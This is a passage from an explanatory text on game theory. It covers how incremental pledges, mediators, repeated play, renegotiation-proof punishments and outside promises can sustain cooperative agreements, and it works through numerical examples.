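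Their remedy limits how much anyone can promise at once. The players make small public pledges over many rounds, continuing only while everybody agrees. In one example, two players get 0 each at the only equilibrium, where both play A. If both play B, they get 10 and −3, and if they play differently, they lose 2 each. Player 1 pledges six times to pay player 2 a further 1 if both play B, which changes their payoffs there to 4 and 3. If either departs from the plan, they stop pledging and play A. A single pledge is too small to upset the equilibrium at A, so the threat to return to it stays credible throughout. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any division of the highest total payoff that gives every player more than the starting equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee that the players will find such a division or agree on which one to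 aim for.

### Handing the move to a mediator

A mediator in the sense of Monderer and Tennenholtz plays for the players who choose to hand over their move, while the others play for themselves. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for each possible set of players who hand over. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, and the same rule works in Konishi and colleagues' game. The mediator plays b for both players if both hand over, and a for a player who hands over alone. A player's payoffs are then as follows.

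| What the other player does | Hand over | Play a | Play b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Plays a | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Plays b | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Letting the mediator choose is never worse for a player than choosing for oneself, and if both players do it, each gets 1. The mediator uses no payments or fines. It makes one player's b conditional on the other's, which neither player could do alone. Both players choosing a is still an equilibrium, but they can now leave it by both handing their choice to the mediator, and neither would then go back to choosing for themselves.

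In a strong mediated equilibrium, all players hand their choices to a mediator and no group gains by withdrawing. In the X and Y game from Grandjean and colleagues' experiment, a pair could go from 8 to 16 each by switching to Y. Suppose a mediator plays X for all three players if all hand over their choices, and Y for whoever has handed over if anyone withdraws. Two players who withdraw and choose Y now get only 4 each, because the mediator also plays Y for the third. If one of them chooses X instead, that player gets 0 and the other gets 16, so each averages 8 if they toss a coin for the roles. The pair therefore no longer gains by coordinating secretly. The mediator could raise everyone's average to 10.67 by drawing two of the three players at random to play Y whenever all hand over, and no pair could match that by withdrawing.

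Ivanov and colleagues report Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that, in symmetric games, some mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff through an arrangement that no single player would leave. It is harder to keep groups from leaving. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, a 2023 paper, reports that Monderer and Tennenholtz guarantee strong equilibria for several classes of mediators, some of which play on the players' behalf.

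Somebody also has to design the mediator's rule. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator and the players together by reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from the payoffs they receive. When they trained the mediator only to maximise the total payoff, players sometimes refused to hand over control to it, or stayed out to exploit those who had. They addressed this by adding constraints that made handing over worthwhile for each player. They didn't attempt the strong version, because the number of groups to check grows exponentially with the number of players.

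### Playing again

Repeated play can make an agreement hold without a court or a mediator. Suppose the two players in Konishi and colleagues' game play again with probability δ after every round. They agree to choose b until someone chooses a, and to choose a in every round after that.

1. Keeping the agreement pays 1 a round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.
2. Breaking it pays 2 once and 0 from then on.
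3. The agreement holds if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, so δ must be at least 1/2.

The required δ rises with the gain from deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma that Ivanov and colleagues use, a lone defector gets 7, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0, so δ must be at least 5/7. Group deviations can also raise the required δ. In the X and Y game, no single player gains by leaving all-X, but a pair that switches to Y gets 16 in one round and, if everyone then plays Y for good, 4 a round instead of 8, so δ must be at least 2/3 to deter the pair. If the players know which round is the last, the agreement fails in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

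The players may not carry out the punishment. After player 1 breaks the agreement on b, choosing a forever hurts player 2 as much as player 1, and both would gain by returning to b. If player 1 expects to be forgiven, breaking the agreement gives player 1 a payoff of 2 now and 1 in each later round, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it.

A punishment that benefits the injured player avoids this problem. Suppose player 1 must choose b for one round while player 2 chooses a, after which both return to b. Player 2 gets 2 in that round but would get only 1 by forgiving, so player 2 won't agree to skip the punishment. Player 1 gets −3 in that round by accepting. Refusing gives 0 and brings the same demand in the next round, so player 1 accepts only if the later rounds on b are worth at least 3, which requires δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 3/4. Making the agreement safe from renegotiation in this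 way takes more patience than before, when δ ≥ 1/2 was enough.

### Support that can be temporary

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement on b lasts only as long as something enforces it. If the court stops collecting penalties or the mediator stops operating, the players are back in the original game, where the agreement isn't self-enforcing because each of them gains by choosing a. If the game is repeated, the players can enforce the agreement themselves, but it still fails once they no longer expect to meet again.

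Other agreements need help only at the start. On the eight-player ring with a = 1.5, the end members block every group smaller than the whole ring when there are no payments. Four adjacent players can leave all-B if they can pay one another. Switching gives the middle two 3 each and the end two 1.5 each. If each middle member pays 0.6 to the end member beside them, the middle two get 2.4 each and the end two get 2.1 each, all above the 2 they had before. The promise to pay has to be binding, because the end members would stay on A after the switch even without the money, so the middle two would have no reason to pay. Once the four have switched, their neighbours join one at a time, and the ring stays on A after the payments stop.

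Suppose an outsider to Aumann's stag hunt promises 7.5 to any hunter who is left alone with the stag. Hunting stag then gives 9 instead of 8 if the partner does the same, and 7.5 instead of 7 if the partner takes a hare, so neither hunter needs to be 7/8 sure of the other. Both hunt stag, and the outsider pays nothing. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* reports a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that such promises can make any pure Nash equilibrium a dominant choice for every player, with payments due only if someone departs from it. The method works only if the agreement is already an equilibrium. In Konishi and colleagues' two-player example, b is not an equilibrium, so an outsider using only rewards would have to pay each player at least 1 every time they kept their word.
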